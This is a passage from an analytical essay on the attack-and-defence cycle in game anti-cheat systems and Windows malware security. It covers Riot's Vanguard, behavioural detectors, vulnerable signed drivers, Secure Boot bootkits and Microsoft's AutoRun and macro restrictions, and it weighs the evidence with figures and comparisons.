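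| Kernel | The core of Windows | The most popular kind, since it usually needs no extra hardware |
| DMA | Attached hardware | Of little use in *League of Legends*, where the player's computer receives little hidden information |
| Pixelbot | The picture on the screen | Powerful in *Valorant*, where one quick shot can decide a fight |
| Start-up | Firmware | More popular in *League of Legends* |
| Tampering | The anti-cheat program | Usually an attempt to escape a hardware ban or a security requirement |
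| Behavioural | Unknown | Riot's servers caught the player from the way he played |

Internal cheats, the older kind, work inside the game program. If they account for less than a tenth of 0.7%, they affect fewer than about one match in 1,400. Koskinas explains that Vanguard either prevents them or detects them quickly, so their sellers get few returning customers. Internal cheats are close to disappearing from Riot's games, but players can still cheat in other ways.

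The 0.7% figure, like a ban count, seems to leave out cheaters Riot never caught, because Riot classified each affected match by what the cheater was using at the time of the ban.

Still, the level appears low and fairly steady. In January 2025 Koskinas had put cheating in ranked *Valorant* matches at below 1% worldwide. The two figures cover different games, so they don't show a trend, but neither suggests that cheating was getting out of control.

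Keeping the rate that low takes a lot of work, as the preceding holidays showed. Riot stops releasing updates during its winter break, so cheat developers face no new detections for a few weeks. Over the break at the end of 2024, cheating rose in several regions and briefly reached 10% of ranked games in Brazil. The worldwide rate fell below 1% again after staff returned and updates resumed. People also have more time to play and cheat during holidays, so the pause may not explain the whole rise. But Koskinas noted that the spikes matched the pause almost exactly, and he treated it as the cause.

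The low rate therefore depends on constant work, and Riot has also needed stronger tools to maintain it. Between 2020 and 2026 it added a driver that loads at start-up, bans tied to a computer's security chip, firmware requirements and restrictions on attached devices. So the contest is still escalating, even if the average player rarely meets a cheater.

### Why the driver could stop running at start-up

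On 24 June 2026 Riot relaxed its approach by letting players with sufficiently secure computers choose an "on-demand" mode, in which Vanguard starts with the game and stops after it.

Riot had kept Vanguard's driver running all day because cheats often enter the kernel through legitimate drivers that contain security flaws. A cheat that did this before Vanguard started could hide indefinitely, because Vanguard had no record of what had happened earlier. Koskinas estimates that nearly a third of Vanguard's work is dealing with these flawed drivers.

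Windows 11 version 25H2 introduced the Runtime Driver Attestation Report, a feature Microsoft worked on with Riot. Whenever a driver loads, Windows adds it to a record protected by the computer's security chip. Software can add to the record but cannot remove an entry without visibly corrupting the whole record. When the player opens the game, Vanguard reads the record to check whether a dangerous driver has run since the computer started. According to Koskinas, the record contains only each driver's name and a digital fingerprint of its code, and no personal information.

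A cheat that controlled Windows from startup could falsify such a record, so Riot also requires Secure Boot, the IOMMU and memory integrity. FACEIT had told its players to switch memory integrity off, but on this point at least, protecting the game no longer requires making the computer less secure.

About 35% of Riot's players already met all the conditions, and Koskinas wrote that the share was growing by 1 to 2% a month. Another 3% had hardware that could not meet them. The other 62% or so had suitable hardware but needed to change settings or update Windows. Some of those settings are in firmware menus that Koskinas describes as anywhere from intimidating to incomprehensible. The conditions still applied in November, according to GamerGuru's *League of Legends Vanguard on-demand mode* (2026).

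This is less intrusive for players who qualify, because a game company's driver no longer runs in the kernel while they work or do their banking. They give up little if their computers came with the protections already on, and the protections also guard against malware. A cheater gains nothing by refusing the protections, because Vanguard then runs from start-up as before.

But the computer as a whole is under more control than it was in 2020. Microsoft and the hardware manufacturers now do much of what Vanguard used to do, and the player has to accept their restrictions instead of Riot's. Koskinas wrote that Riot might add more checks, and that it plans to keep them optional only until a player reaches the most competitive levels or uses an unusual device. He also wrote that each additional percent of players who qualify frees a percent of Riot's resources to pursue pixelbots.

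So the change mostly moves the burden to the platform. That can still be an improvement, because if Windows does the checking once, every game can use the result, and players don't need a separate permanent driver for each one. TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026) reports that Windows will assess a computer's protections and share the result with applications such as Blizzard's Battle.net, with a general release planned for 2027.

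When many defenders rely on the same checks, an error in those checks can affect all of them. In the motherboard flaw of 2025, the firmware reported that a protection was working when it was not. Al-Sharifi wrote that the flaw would have defeated every existing measure against DMA cheats, including those of other companies.

### Watching how people play

Another defence uses match records on the company's servers and does not inspect the player's computer. Any cheat has to affect what happens in the match, which the servers record. The player cannot alter those records, and the company learns nothing about the player's other files and programs.

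Valve was early to use machine learning to find cheaters on a large scale. Its Overwatch system already had experienced *Counter-Strike* players watch recordings of suspects and decide whether they had cheated. Valve then trained a neural network, VACnet, to find suspects by the way they aimed and fired. John McDonald, a Valve programmer, told a developers' conference in 2018 that the human judges convicted 80 to 95% of the suspects VACnet sent them, compared with 15 to 30% of those reported by other players. Those figures are little help in estimating how many cheaters VACnet missed, because its conviction rate covers only the suspects it selected.

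Riot's servers also ban some *Valorant* players for their behaviour alone, mostly those who cheat blatantly. The same approach can catch people who use no cheat program. Out of Games' *Riot's Vanguard Anti-Boost Hits VALORANT as 296K Accounts Punished for Rank Manipulation* reports that by September 2026 Riot had punished 296,416 accounts for rank manipulation, such as having a stronger player log in and win matches for someone else. Scanning the computer would not reveal this, because nothing on it is unusual.

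Subtler cheating is harder to recognise. *XGUARDIAN* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026) presents a detector that examines how a player's aim moves from about a second before each kill until shortly after it. An aiming program may make the view jump in ways a hand cannot. A player using a cheat to see through walls may hardly move his aim, because he is already aiming where his opponent will appear.

They tested it on recordings of *Counter-Strike 2* from 5EPlay, a large gaming platform. The data covered 2,903 matches and 5,486 players, 350 of them cheaters. 5EPlay's existing anti-cheat system made a first selection, and people then checked every label. A cheater whom both missed would count as honest in the test.

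Zhang and colleagues report that the system reached up to 90.7% recall with a false-positive rate of 4.1%, but they calculated both figures in an unusual way. Recall normally means the share of cheaters caught. Theirs is an average over cheaters and honest players, weighted by group size. More than nine in ten players were honest, so it mainly reflects how many honest players the system cleared. Their false-positive rate always equals one minus their weighted precision, not the share of honest players flagged.

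The ordinary figures can be worked out from the other results. In the main test, with 127 cheaters and 1,754 honest players, the published scores fit only a narrow range of outcomes:

| | Flagged as a cheater | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 127 cheaters | About 96 (75%) | About 31 |
| 1,754 honest players | About 178 (10%) | About 1,576 |

The new detector caught about three-quarters of the cheaters, but about two-thirds of the players it flagged were innocent. Zhang and colleagues report 47.5% recall and a 10.1% false-positive rate for 5EPlay's existing system. If those figures are typical, the new detector finds many more cheaters but accuses honest players about as often.

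A false-positive rate of 10% would make automatic bans unworkable. 5EPlay handles up to 150,000 matches a day, with ten players in a standard match. If that rate held for all players, the system would flag about 150,000 innocent performances every day. Zhang and colleagues instead want people to review each case, and their system shows the reviewer which moments looked suspicious. In a small trial with four reviewers, this usually made reviewing faster, and all four correctly cleared an innocent player whom the system had flagged.

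Zhang and colleagues also tested the system on 22 cheaters whose aim was close to the honest average in at least one respect, and it caught 18. These were the existing cheaters who happened to look most normal, and they had not studied the detector, so the test does not show what would happen after cheat developers adapted to it. Zhang and colleagues argue that a cheat that perfectly imitates an ordinary player gives no advantage worth having. That is true of aiming, but a player who learns where his opponents are can benefit without aiming any differently. They accept that their system cannot catch someone who uses a cheat to see through walls but switches it off during fights, or someone who secretly passes information to teammates.

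### Why the defenders expect no end

Koskinas, of Riot, wrote in 2020 that "this isn't a war we'll ever win completely," and in 2025 that the company could never stop fighting cheaters. His main reason is that the games are free, so a banned player can always return with a new account, and the most committed cheaters will spend thousands of dollars to do so. Riot also has an incentive to present its anti-cheat work as permanently necessary, because its product depends on fair matches, but the holiday figures support his claim.

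By 2026, people were using AI coding tools to write their own cheats, and Riot was finding more cheat programs than ever, many of them used by only one person. A scanner that needs a signature for each program would struggle with so many. Koskinas reports that Vanguard has kept pace because it concentrates on the ways into the kernel, which are far fewer than the cheats that use them.

A defender who cannot end the contest can still try to slow it down, which is why Riot delays some of its bans. In *League of Legends* it banned the most obvious cheaters first and waited a random period before banning the least effective ones, so that cheat suppliers could not tell how Riot had detected their software. Even so, the median *Valorant* cheater in 2024 completed only six games before a ban, and Koskinas thought that was about as fast as the technology allowed.

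Riot applied the same thinking to bots, programs that play *League of Legends* unattended to prepare accounts for sale or for banned players. It concentrated on the bots that human players would meet instead of banning every bot it detected. By 2020 about 80% of the bots were playing in teams of five against the game's own computer opponents, where they didn't disturb human players. There were as many bots as before, but complaints about them had fallen sharply.

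## Case history: malware and endpoint security from 1986 to 2026

Brain, the first widely known virus for IBM personal computers, appeared in 1986 and spread on floppy disks. Over the next forty years, malware moved through many of the same layers as cheats, from ordinary programs into the kernel and into the code that starts the computer. At first the defenders were antivirus companies, whose products looked for malicious files. Many now sell broader products that protect endpoints, such as computers and phones.

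### From fixed patterns to simulated machines

Nachenberg, an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec, describes the first decade of this contest from the defenders' side in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (1997).

Early viruses attached identical copies of themselves to other programs. An antivirus researcher would find a sequence of instructions that appeared in every copy and in no other program, and add it to the scanner as a signature. Searching whole files for hundreds of signatures was slow on the computers of the time, but almost all viruses were smaller than 4 kilobytes, and most sat at the beginning or end of the program they infected. Antivirus companies therefore designed scanners that could find the vast majority of viruses by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each program.

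Virus writers responded by encrypting most of the virus with a different key in each copy. The short routine that decrypted it had to stay unencrypted and was the same in every copy, so scanners looked for that. But some of these routines contained only 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, and a short pattern is more likely to appear in a harmless program by chance. To avoid false positives, Nachenberg's team made the scanner try to decrypt anything suspicious and check what was inside. This often worked because most of the viruses used weak encryption.

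Polymorphic viruses, which changed form with each infection, came next. They carried a program that wrote a new decryption routine each time, in some cases from billions of billions of billions of possibilities, so scanners had no fixed pattern to find. Researchers had to write a special detection program for each of the more complex viruses, which could take days or months. These detection programs often slowed the scanner and mistook innocent programs for viruses.

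In the mid-1990s several companies found a better way to detect polymorphic viruses. However well such a virus is disguised on disk, it has to decrypt itself before it can do anything. The new scanners ran each program inside a simulated computer, where it could do no damage, and searched the simulated memory as it ran. Once a virus had decrypted itself, its main part was the same in every copy, so ordinary signatures worked again. Researchers could now add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours.

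That reversed which side had to work harder. Virus writers often spent weeks or months on a program for changing a virus's form, and a researcher could defeat it in an afternoon. Nachenberg thought the battle with existing polymorphic viruses was "under control", but that defenders were far from winning the wider war.

He also knew the method had gaps. The scanner needed a rule for when to stop running each program. Five minutes per program would have caught almost every polymorphic virus, but no customer would have waited that long. Nachenberg compared the problem to Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another will ever finish, which is closely related to Cohen's proof about virus detectors. The simulation could also fail if a virus needed a different model of processor, and simulating some twenty models for every file would have made the scanner unusably slow. Nachenberg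 warned that viruses able to escape the simulation might be no harder to write than those already in circulation.

### How much of this the defenders caused

By November 1996 virus writers had produced more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, the operating system on most PCs before Windows. Six years earlier there were only a handful of PC viruses. Nachenberg attributes the viruses' growing complexity "at least partially" to antivirus companies' efforts.

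The order of events supports him. Encryption and changes of form mainly serve to defeat scanners. They don't help a virus spread or do damage, so virus writers would have had little reason to add them if there had been no scanners. The growth in the number of viruses is harder to blame on the defenders, because the number of PCs and of people who could program them was rising too. The figure of 10,000 counts viruses written, not computers infected, so it doesn't show how far protection was failing.

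Nachenberg also says that polymorphic viruses were a "small minority". The escalation was real, but most of the viruses he counted were not part of its last and most expensive stage. Before simulated machines came into use, some antivirus companies could not afford to analyse the polymorphic viruses and concentrated on the ordinary ones.

### Into the kernel with someone else's driver

Like some cheats, rootkits hid from scanners by taking control of the kernel. Microsoft responded by restricting what could run in the kernel and what could change it.

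The most important rule is that Windows requires a digital signature on every driver. *Unveiling BYOVD Threats* (Monzani, Parata and colleagues, 2026) dates this requirement to the 64-bit version of Windows Vista, which reached consumers in 2007. Developers now send their drivers to Microsoft, which checks them before signing. Another Windows feature, Kernel Patch Protection, looks for changes to critical parts of the kernel. When Collins, Muench and Chothia changed one of these parts as a test, the feature crashed their computer (*Watching the Watchers*, Black Hat security conference, August 2025). Since Windows 8.1, security products have been able to run as protected processes, which even an administrator cannot shut down.

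Malware writers could no longer simply install a driver of their own. They sometimes got Microsoft to sign a malicious one, but Monzani and colleagues consider this risky for them. More often, they used another company's legitimate, signed driver that contained a flaw. Windows accepts the driver because its digital signature is valid, and the flaw then gives the malware access to the kernel. Even if the driver's maker fixed the flaw years ago, the attack still works if Windows accepts the old version.

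By this point the attacker usually controls an administrator's account, since Windows won't load a driver without one. The driver lets the attacker do things that Windows forbids even to administrators, such as shutting down the security product. The technique has become routine. According to Guardsix's *BYOVD*, the security company ESET counted almost 90 tools for disabling endpoint security products in March 2026, and 54 of them used flawed signed drivers.

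Microsoft's signing rule displaced attackers from unsigned drivers to signed ones. It also made their work harder, because an attacker can write any number of new viruses but has to find an existing flawed driver that carries another company's digital signature. The 54 tools shared only 35 drivers, so blocking those 35 would have disrupted all of the tools, at least until their developers found replacements.

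Microsoft keeps a blocklist of drivers that Windows should not load, and Windows 11 applies it by default. When Monzani and colleagues collected their data, the list had 420 drivers, while a list kept by volunteers had 1,805. The gap is smaller than it looks because different versions of one driver count separately. After combining the two lists and removing drivers that modern Windows would not load, they had 917 drivers with only 392 different names.

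Microsoft has reason to be careful about adding to its list of blocked drivers, because blocking a driver can disable hardware that people depend on. But the list lacked one of Microsoft's own old drivers, whose flaw had been public since 2010. Monzani and colleagues found four programs that abused that driver.

### Searching for drivers on neither list

Like a list of virus signatures, a blocklist is limited to what somebody has already found. Monzani and colleagues looked for what the existing blocklists had missed.

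Most systems for testing malware watch ordinary programs, so they may record that a driver loaded but not what it did afterwards. The researchers ran Windows in a virtual machine and observed its kernel from outside, where malware in the machine could not easily interfere. They assembled one set of the 917 signed drivers from the combined lists and a second set of 5,589 signed drivers that had no reported flaw but used kernel functions attackers often abuse.

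They then searched VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files with many antivirus products, for programs that had placed any of these drivers on a computer. They removed near-duplicates and ran each remaining program for two minutes.

| | Drivers already known to be flawed | Drivers with no reported flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 2,995 | 5,784 |
| Programs that loaded a driver | 1,471 | 1,412 |
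| Programs that triggered suspicious driver behaviour | 304 | 442 |
| Drivers linked to the programs | 162 | 611 |
| Drivers that loaded during the test | 106 | 118 |
| Drivers that behaved suspiciously | 44 | 48 |

The test covered 8,779 programs and 773 drivers, counting drivers that share a name as one. The 48 drivers in the bottom right corner matter most because none had a known history of abuse. Monzani and colleagues examined them by hand and reported seven to Microsoft and the drivers' makers as newly discovered flawed drivers. As of July 2025, none of the companies had replied.

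Of the 442 programs in the right-hand column, 391 triggered only an unusual use of memory that can simply be poor programming, so these results do not establish that 48 dangerous drivers had escaped notice. The researchers also treat 5,530 of the tested programs as possibly harmless, because fewer than six antivirus products had flagged each one.

But the system misses a lot. Of the drivers already known to be flawed, 106 loaded, but the system recognised suspicious behaviour in only 44. Most of the others let malware write to the kernel's memory, which the system generally doesn't track because that would make it too slow. So the true number of usable drivers missing from both lists is at least seven and probably higher.

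Memory integrity offers only partial protection because it blocks unapproved code, and a signed driver is approved. Monzani and colleagues report that some flawed drivers still load with the feature on, although they did not run their own test with it on.

### Whether anti-cheat makers blocked the drivers first

Cheat developers use flawed drivers too, so anti-cheat companies and endpoint security companies often need to block the same ones. That makes it possible to compare how quickly they act.

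Collins, Muench and Chothia of the University of Birmingham traced the history of a driver from the hardware maker Gigabyte that turned up both in ransomware attacks and on a game-cheating forum. The anti-cheat product BattlEye blocked it, and so did an endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, which monitors a company's computers for signs of attack. From this and similar cases, the researchers concluded that cheats and anti-cheats "move faster than malware & EDRs". They also listed four other drivers that criminals had used. Several anti-cheat products block all four.

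This is weak evidence for a general rule. Only the Gigabyte case has a timeline. The other four show that the two industries block some of the same drivers, but not which blocked them first. The cases are also not a random sample of flawed drivers, so endpoint products may have blocked others first.

Still, anti-cheat companies could plausibly be faster than endpoint companies at blocking drivers. Cheat developers discuss drivers on public forums that anti-cheat companies can read, while a ransomware gang has good reason to keep a useful driver secret. Mistakes by anti-cheat companies also do less harm. If BattlEye wrongly blocks a driver, a player may miss an evening's gaming, but an endpoint product that makes the same mistake in a hospital could disable equipment that patients need. If anti-cheat companies are faster, endpoint companies could get early warning of some attacks by watching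 which drivers anti-cheat products block.

### When the defence does the damage

In July 2024 a faulty update to Falcon, CrowdStrike's endpoint security product, crashed Windows computers around the world. No attacker was involved. Falcon had a driver in the kernel, where one error can stop the whole machine. The same error in an ordinary program would probably have stopped only that program.

The contest with attackers made such an accident more likely in two ways. It was one reason security companies had put their products in the kernel, and it gave them a reason to send updates quickly, before attackers could adapt. An update sent that quickly may reach every customer before anyone notices a mistake in it.

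Drivers written for defence can also help attackers, because each one gives them another signed driver to try to exploit. Monzani and colleagues describe malware that used a driver from the anti-malware company Zemana to shut down Microsoft's antivirus product, Windows Defender. A flaw in the game company Capcom's anti-cheat driver let attackers run their own code in the kernel.

One defence can also weaken another. Collins and colleagues found that Riot's Vanguard suppresses part of Microsoft's Kernel Patch Protection so that it can set its own trap for unapproved code. They nevertheless think highly of the result.

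In September 2024, two months after the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft met security companies to discuss how to make their products more reliable without weakening them. The main result is the Windows endpoint security platform, which became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), it lets a security product outside the kernel monitor activity involving files, running programs and system settings, and block it where necessary. Windows handles the work that has to happen closer to the kernel. If a product causes problems during startup, Windows can try to recover by itself.

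Maldonado (2026), in *Microsoft cierra el kernel de Windows a los antivirus*, presents this as Microsoft closing the kernel to antivirus products. Microsoft's own claim is more modest. It says that the platform reduces the need for kernel drivers, and it has not announced a ban on them. Most products don't use the platform yet either:

| Planned date | Products |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2026 | Bitdefender Antivirus Free, Sophos Endpoint |
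| First quarter of 2027 | CrowdStrike Falcon, ESET Endpoint Protection, Microsoft Defender (preview only) |
| First half of 2027 | Products from SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI |

Even these products may keep their drivers. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu calls the platform a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon already provides. Bitdefender's Florin Virlan calls it an alternative foundation outside the kernel, which suggests a bigger change.

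CrowdStrike has a reason to be cautious, because a product with no driver of its own depends on the kernel for accurate information. The early scanners did too, and rootkits exploited that dependence. Leaving the kernel is safe only if Microsoft can keep malicious code out of it, so gaps in the driver blocklist matter more as security companies withdraw. If Microsoft succeeds, endpoint security will have become less intrusive without losing protection, much as Vanguard did when it stopped running all day on computers with strong enough built-in protections.

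### A repaired flaw that attackers still use

Microsoft repaired a flaw in the Windows start-up files in January 2022. Attackers were still using it in 2026.

The flaw lets malware get past Secure Boot's check of start-up code. The first malware known to use it was BlackLotus, which was advertised on criminal forums in late 2022. In March 2023, ESET confirmed that BlackLotus worked on fully updated Windows 11 computers (WeLiveSecurity, *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit*, 2023). Microsoft's update had replaced the flawed files, but the old files still had valid digital signatures, so BlackLotus brought its own copies of them.

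Closing the route completely requires revocation, which means giving a computer a list of the old files, or of the certificate behind them, so that it can refuse to run them. According to the US National Security Agency's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* of June 2023, Microsoft's updates had not revoked trust in the old files, and administrators should not consider the threat fully dealt with. Revocation is risky because a computer that still needs one of the old files will no longer start, so Microsoft left administrators to carry out some of the steps by hand.

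Many did not. In October 2026 the Russian security company Kaspersky described a successor to BlackLotus in *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026). According to The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026), attackers used BlackX against diplomatic organisations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan early that year. Kaspersky suspects APT41, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state. The attackers had already broken into the networks by other means and gained administrator privileges. They then used BlackX to weaken Windows' defences before Windows started, which helped them stay hidden and keep their access.

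Kaspersky's researchers think the group chose the old flaw deliberately, expecting that few organisations had understood the need for the manual steps. The certificate behind the flawed files expired on 19 October 2026, but only revocation stops computers from accepting them.

In this case, the attackers looked for computers on which nobody had finished installing an existing, better defence, so they did not have to invent a way round it. An attack can therefore continue for years without escalation if the defenders publish a remedy but leave its most disruptive part to the customer.

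Revocation can be faster. On 16 February 2026 ESET reported eleven other start-up programs that carried Microsoft's digital signature and contained flaws about ten years old. Microsoft revoked them less than four months later, in its regular update of 9 June, three weeks after the date first planned (ESET, *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, 2026). Most of the delay came before the report, during the years when nobody noticed that computers still trusted these programs. An attacker could have used them on most modern computers, even if the owner had never installed the software they came from.

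### Attacks that died and attacks that changed form

Some kinds of malware have disappeared, but often because the technology they needed disappeared first.

| Kind of attack | What became of it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses that spread on floppy disks | Died out | People stopped using floppy disks |
| Viruses that worked only on DOS or on one old processor | Died out | Owners replaced their computers |
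| Viruses with a fixed pattern | Many changed form | Scanners learned to recognise them |
| Malware with its own unsigned driver | Moved to flawed signed drivers | Windows began to require digital signatures |
| Malware that runs before the operating system | Moved from floppy disks to modern start-up files | Computers began to start in a different way |

The first two rows fit the definition of an ending, but they give little evidence about whether a defence can end a class of attack. Antivirus software made floppy-disk viruses less common, but they finally disappeared because people stopped using floppy disks. Virus writers could still spread malware, since USB sticks later offered a similar route through AutoRun, a Windows feature that Microsoft eventually restricted.

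Whether an attack has ended also depends on how broadly one defines it. Attacks no longer spread by floppy disk, but some still take control of a computer at start-up. Brain hid in the part of a floppy disk that a computer reads when it starts. Forty years later, BlackX does something comparable by running before Windows does.

A change of platform can still help a defender who prepares for it. Requiring drivers to be digitally signed on 32-bit Windows would have broken many that people were using. The 64-bit version needed new drivers anyway, so Microsoft could introduce the rule there with much less disruption.

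Histories like this one also leave out most of the attacks that failed. Nachenberg focuses on encrypted and polymorphic viruses because those caused trouble. Someone who wrote one simple virus in 1992, saw every scanner catch it and gave up would be included in the count of 10,000 but not described. VirusTotal has a similar gap because it holds files that people uploaded, so it misses malware that was never finished. Other attacks stop for reasons that have little to do with software, such as police seizing the servers that control a botnet, a network of infected computers. Much of the record also comes from companies such as Symantec, ESET and Kaspersky, which sell protection and have little reason to write about threats that went away.

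Escalation may be less common than it looks. For example, researchers can count the malware that now gets into the kernel through a flawed signed driver, but they have no count of the malware writers who gave up on the kernel because of the 2007 driver-signing rule.

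## Before and after: defences that closed a whole route

When a company closes an attack route on a known date, and somebody was counting attacks before and after, the change works as a rough natural experiment. This gives better evidence than a case history, which rarely shows what would have happened without the defence. The evidence is most convincing when unaffected computers can serve as a comparison group and nothing else important happened at the same time. Few security changes meet all these conditions, but Microsoft's restriction of AutoRun comes close.

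### AutoRun in 2011

AutoRun let a disc or USB stick start a program when someone inserted it into a Windows computer. Software companies used it to launch their installers, and it also helped worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, spread on USB sticks.

Virus Bulletin (2009) explained that on early versions of Windows XP, plugging in an infected USB stick was enough to run the worm. A later version stopped this, but the worm still ran when the user opened the stick to look at its files. Virus Bulletin also doubted that Microsoft could deal with these worms as it had with the boot viruses of the 1990s, because AutoRun made infection so much easier.

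Microsoft announced a restriction on AutoRun in April 2009 and built it into Windows 7. Owners of older versions could download it from November 2009, but few people look for such updates. On 8 February 2011 Microsoft began sending it to them automatically. Shostack (2011) explains in *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update* that Microsoft waited because AutoRun was a deliberate feature with legitimate uses, and companies that relied on it needed time to change their products. The update did not affect CDs or DVDs, and Microsoft offered a tool to reverse it.

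By May 2011, AutoRun malware infections per scanned computer had fallen 59% from their 2010 level on Windows XP and 74% on Windows Vista, according to Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011). *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 11* (Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues, 2011) gives falls of 62 to 82%, but measures them from January instead of from the previous year.

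Windows 7 already had the restriction, so Faulhaber and colleagues used it as a comparison group when they examined Rimecud, one of the most common worms that abused AutoRun.

| Version of Windows | Effect of the February update | Change in Rimecud infections per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| XP (Service Pack 3) | AutoRun restricted | Down 2.7 |
| Vista (Service Pack 1) | AutoRun restricted | Down 1.3 |
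| Vista (Service Pack 2) | AutoRun restricted | Down 2.2 |
| Windows 7 | None, already restricted | Down 0.1 |

If Rimecud had been dying out for some other reason, infections should have fallen on Windows 7 too. The comparison is imperfect because Windows 7 had the lowest infection rate of any desktop version, which left less room for a fall. But several other malware families were spreading faster on Windows 7 in the same months, and most of them were also spreading faster on XP and Vista, so a general improvement in security cannot explain the drop.

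Infected USB sticks kept moving from computer to computer, but fewer of them caused an infection. Microsoft's antivirus products, which also count attacks they block, detected generic AutoRun worms on 3.72 million computers in the first quarter of 2011 and 3.68 million in the second. The Register (2011) reported that AutoRun malware still caused a little over 400,000 infections in May.

Nobody knows exactly how many of these infections came through AutoRun, because malware such as Conficker could also spread through a flaw in Windows or by guessing passwords. Faulhaber and colleagues estimated that AutoRun accounted for 43% of the infections they analysed, but they did so by dividing each malware family's infections equally among its known routes. That share is therefore much less certain than the fall in infections.

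Some attacks moved to another route. Several AutoRun families had started using a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcuts, which also let them spread by USB stick, and attacks through this flaw rose sharply in the second quarter of 2011. But Microsoft had fixed the flaw in August 2010, so this route reached only computers without the fix and was much narrower than AutoRun had been. eWeek's *Microsoft Says Worm Infections Declining, but Web Attacks Rising* reports that infections by Conficker and AutoRun worms fell by more than another third by late 2012. Attacks through websites were rising, but it is unclear from these figures whether the same criminals had switched to them.

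According to Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011), Windows stopped offering to run programs from a USB stick. Honest users lost very little, because they could still open those programs by hand.

### Office macros in 2022

A macro is a small program inside a document, which a company might use to fill in a spreadsheet automatically. Criminals emailed people documents containing malicious macros. Office normally asked the user before running a macro, so the email had to persuade the victim to click a button. Trend Micro's *Email Threat Landscape Report* describes such documents as the most popular way to get into a computer over the previous seven years.

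Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would disable an old type of Excel macro by default. In February 2022 it announced that Office would also block the newer type, VBA macros, in files from the internet. The security company Proofpoint tracked how criminals responded between October 2021 and June 2022.

| Type of file in email campaigns | Change over the nine months |
|---|---|
| Documents with either type of macro | Down about 66% |
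| Container files and Windows shortcuts together | Up nearly 175% |
| Windows shortcuts alone | Up 1,675% |

These figures come from Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*. A container file, such as a ZIP archive, holds other files. The huge percentage for shortcuts implies that hardly anyone had used them before. Computer Weekly gives counts for part of the fall in macro use, from just under 70 campaigns using VBA macros in October 2021 to just over 21 in June 2022.

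Criminals began moving away from macros before the block was fully in place. The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* reports that Microsoft was still introducing the block in June 2022 and briefly reversed the decision in July because some customers complained. Much of the fall in macro use was therefore a response to the announcements. Someone who compared the months before and after July would have missed that part of the fall and might have concluded that the block did little.

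This is weaker evidence than the AutoRun figures, because there was no group of unaffected computers to compare with. A few large gangs can also change the totals. In March 2022, the group behind the Emotet malware sent so many messages that use of the old Excel macros rose. The decline then resumed, and macros barely appeared in Proofpoint's data by 2023, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

It is harder to say whether fewer people became victims. Trend Micro attributes a fall in the malware it detected in 2022 to Microsoft's block, but detections could also have fallen because its products missed some of the new file types.

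The block did make criminals' work less predictable. They had used the same method for years, but Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* found that afterwards they kept testing new ones, and that no single method replaced macros. When one group found something that worked, others copied it within weeks or months. This made more work for criminals, but defenders also had to keep up with more methods than before.

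By 2025 many attackers no longer relied on a malicious file. Microsoft (2025) reports that 47% of the attacks its Defender Experts service saw over the previous year began with "ClickFix", in which attackers trick people into running a harmful command themselves. Another 35% began with phishing, and only 1% with a software flaw. Those figures come from one monitoring service. Software flaws still matter, since 18% of the breaches Microsoft itself investigated began with an unpatched flaw in a system exposed to the web.

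ClickFix became common more than two years after the macro block, and much else had changed by then, so the block explains at most part of its rise. But both methods depend on deceiving a person, so after Microsoft took away the button that ran a macro, criminals could still look for something else to ask people to do.

### Android's change of programming language

AutoRun and macros were features that worked as intended, but the route Google tried to close came from programming mistakes called memory-safety flaws. These flaws let a program read or write memory it should not touch, and attackers can often use them to take control of the program. C and C++ rely on the programmer to avoid these mistakes, while memory-safe languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent most of them automatically.

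From about 2019 Google wrote more and more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages, and in 2021 it began using Rust for the lower layers of the system. It left most of the old code as it was. Google has published the share of Android's known vulnerabilities that involve memory safety:

| Year | Memory-safety flaws as a share of Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% |
| 2022 | 35% |
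| 2024 | 24% |
| 2025 | Below 20% |

The share fell this far even though millions of lines of old code remained. Google's explanation is that these flaws are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in old code. It estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. So if programmers stop adding new flaws, the total falls even when nobody rewrites the old code.

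In November 2025 Google reported that it had found one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust and repaired it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The shorter time researchers have had to search the Rust code is unlikely to explain a several-thousandfold difference.

Memory-safety flaws fell in number as well as in share, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 by Google's count. Combined with the percentages, those counts imply that other flaws rose from about 70 to about 160 a year, which also lowered the share. Researchers may have found more of these other flaws because they were looking harder. The figures count flaws, not attacks on phones, so they show that memory-safety flaws are becoming rarer but not how attackers have responded.

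The change was gradual, so it has no clear "before" and "after", and Google introduced other protections in the same years. Its advantage is that phone owners did not have to give anything up. Google's programmers did most of the extra work, learning new languages and connecting new code to old.

### League of Legends in 2024

Riot's encryption of *League of Legends* had reduced cheating to fewer than 0.25% of ranked games in 2019, but the improvement did not last. Riot's anti-cheat lead, writing as mirageofpenguins, reported shortly before the company replaced the system in 2024 that more than 10% of ranked games in the top tiers had a cheater. As many as 1 in 15 games worldwide, and 1 in 5 in some regions, had a cheater or a bot.

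Most of the cheaters used scripts, programs that dodge attacks or cast spells with inhuman timing. Someone who used them well won about 80% of ranked games. Cheat developers had beaten Riot's old system, so Riot could no longer see where the trend was heading and had hidden new checks in the game to estimate the size of the problem. Each check worked only once, because cheat developers would find it by studying any bans that followed.

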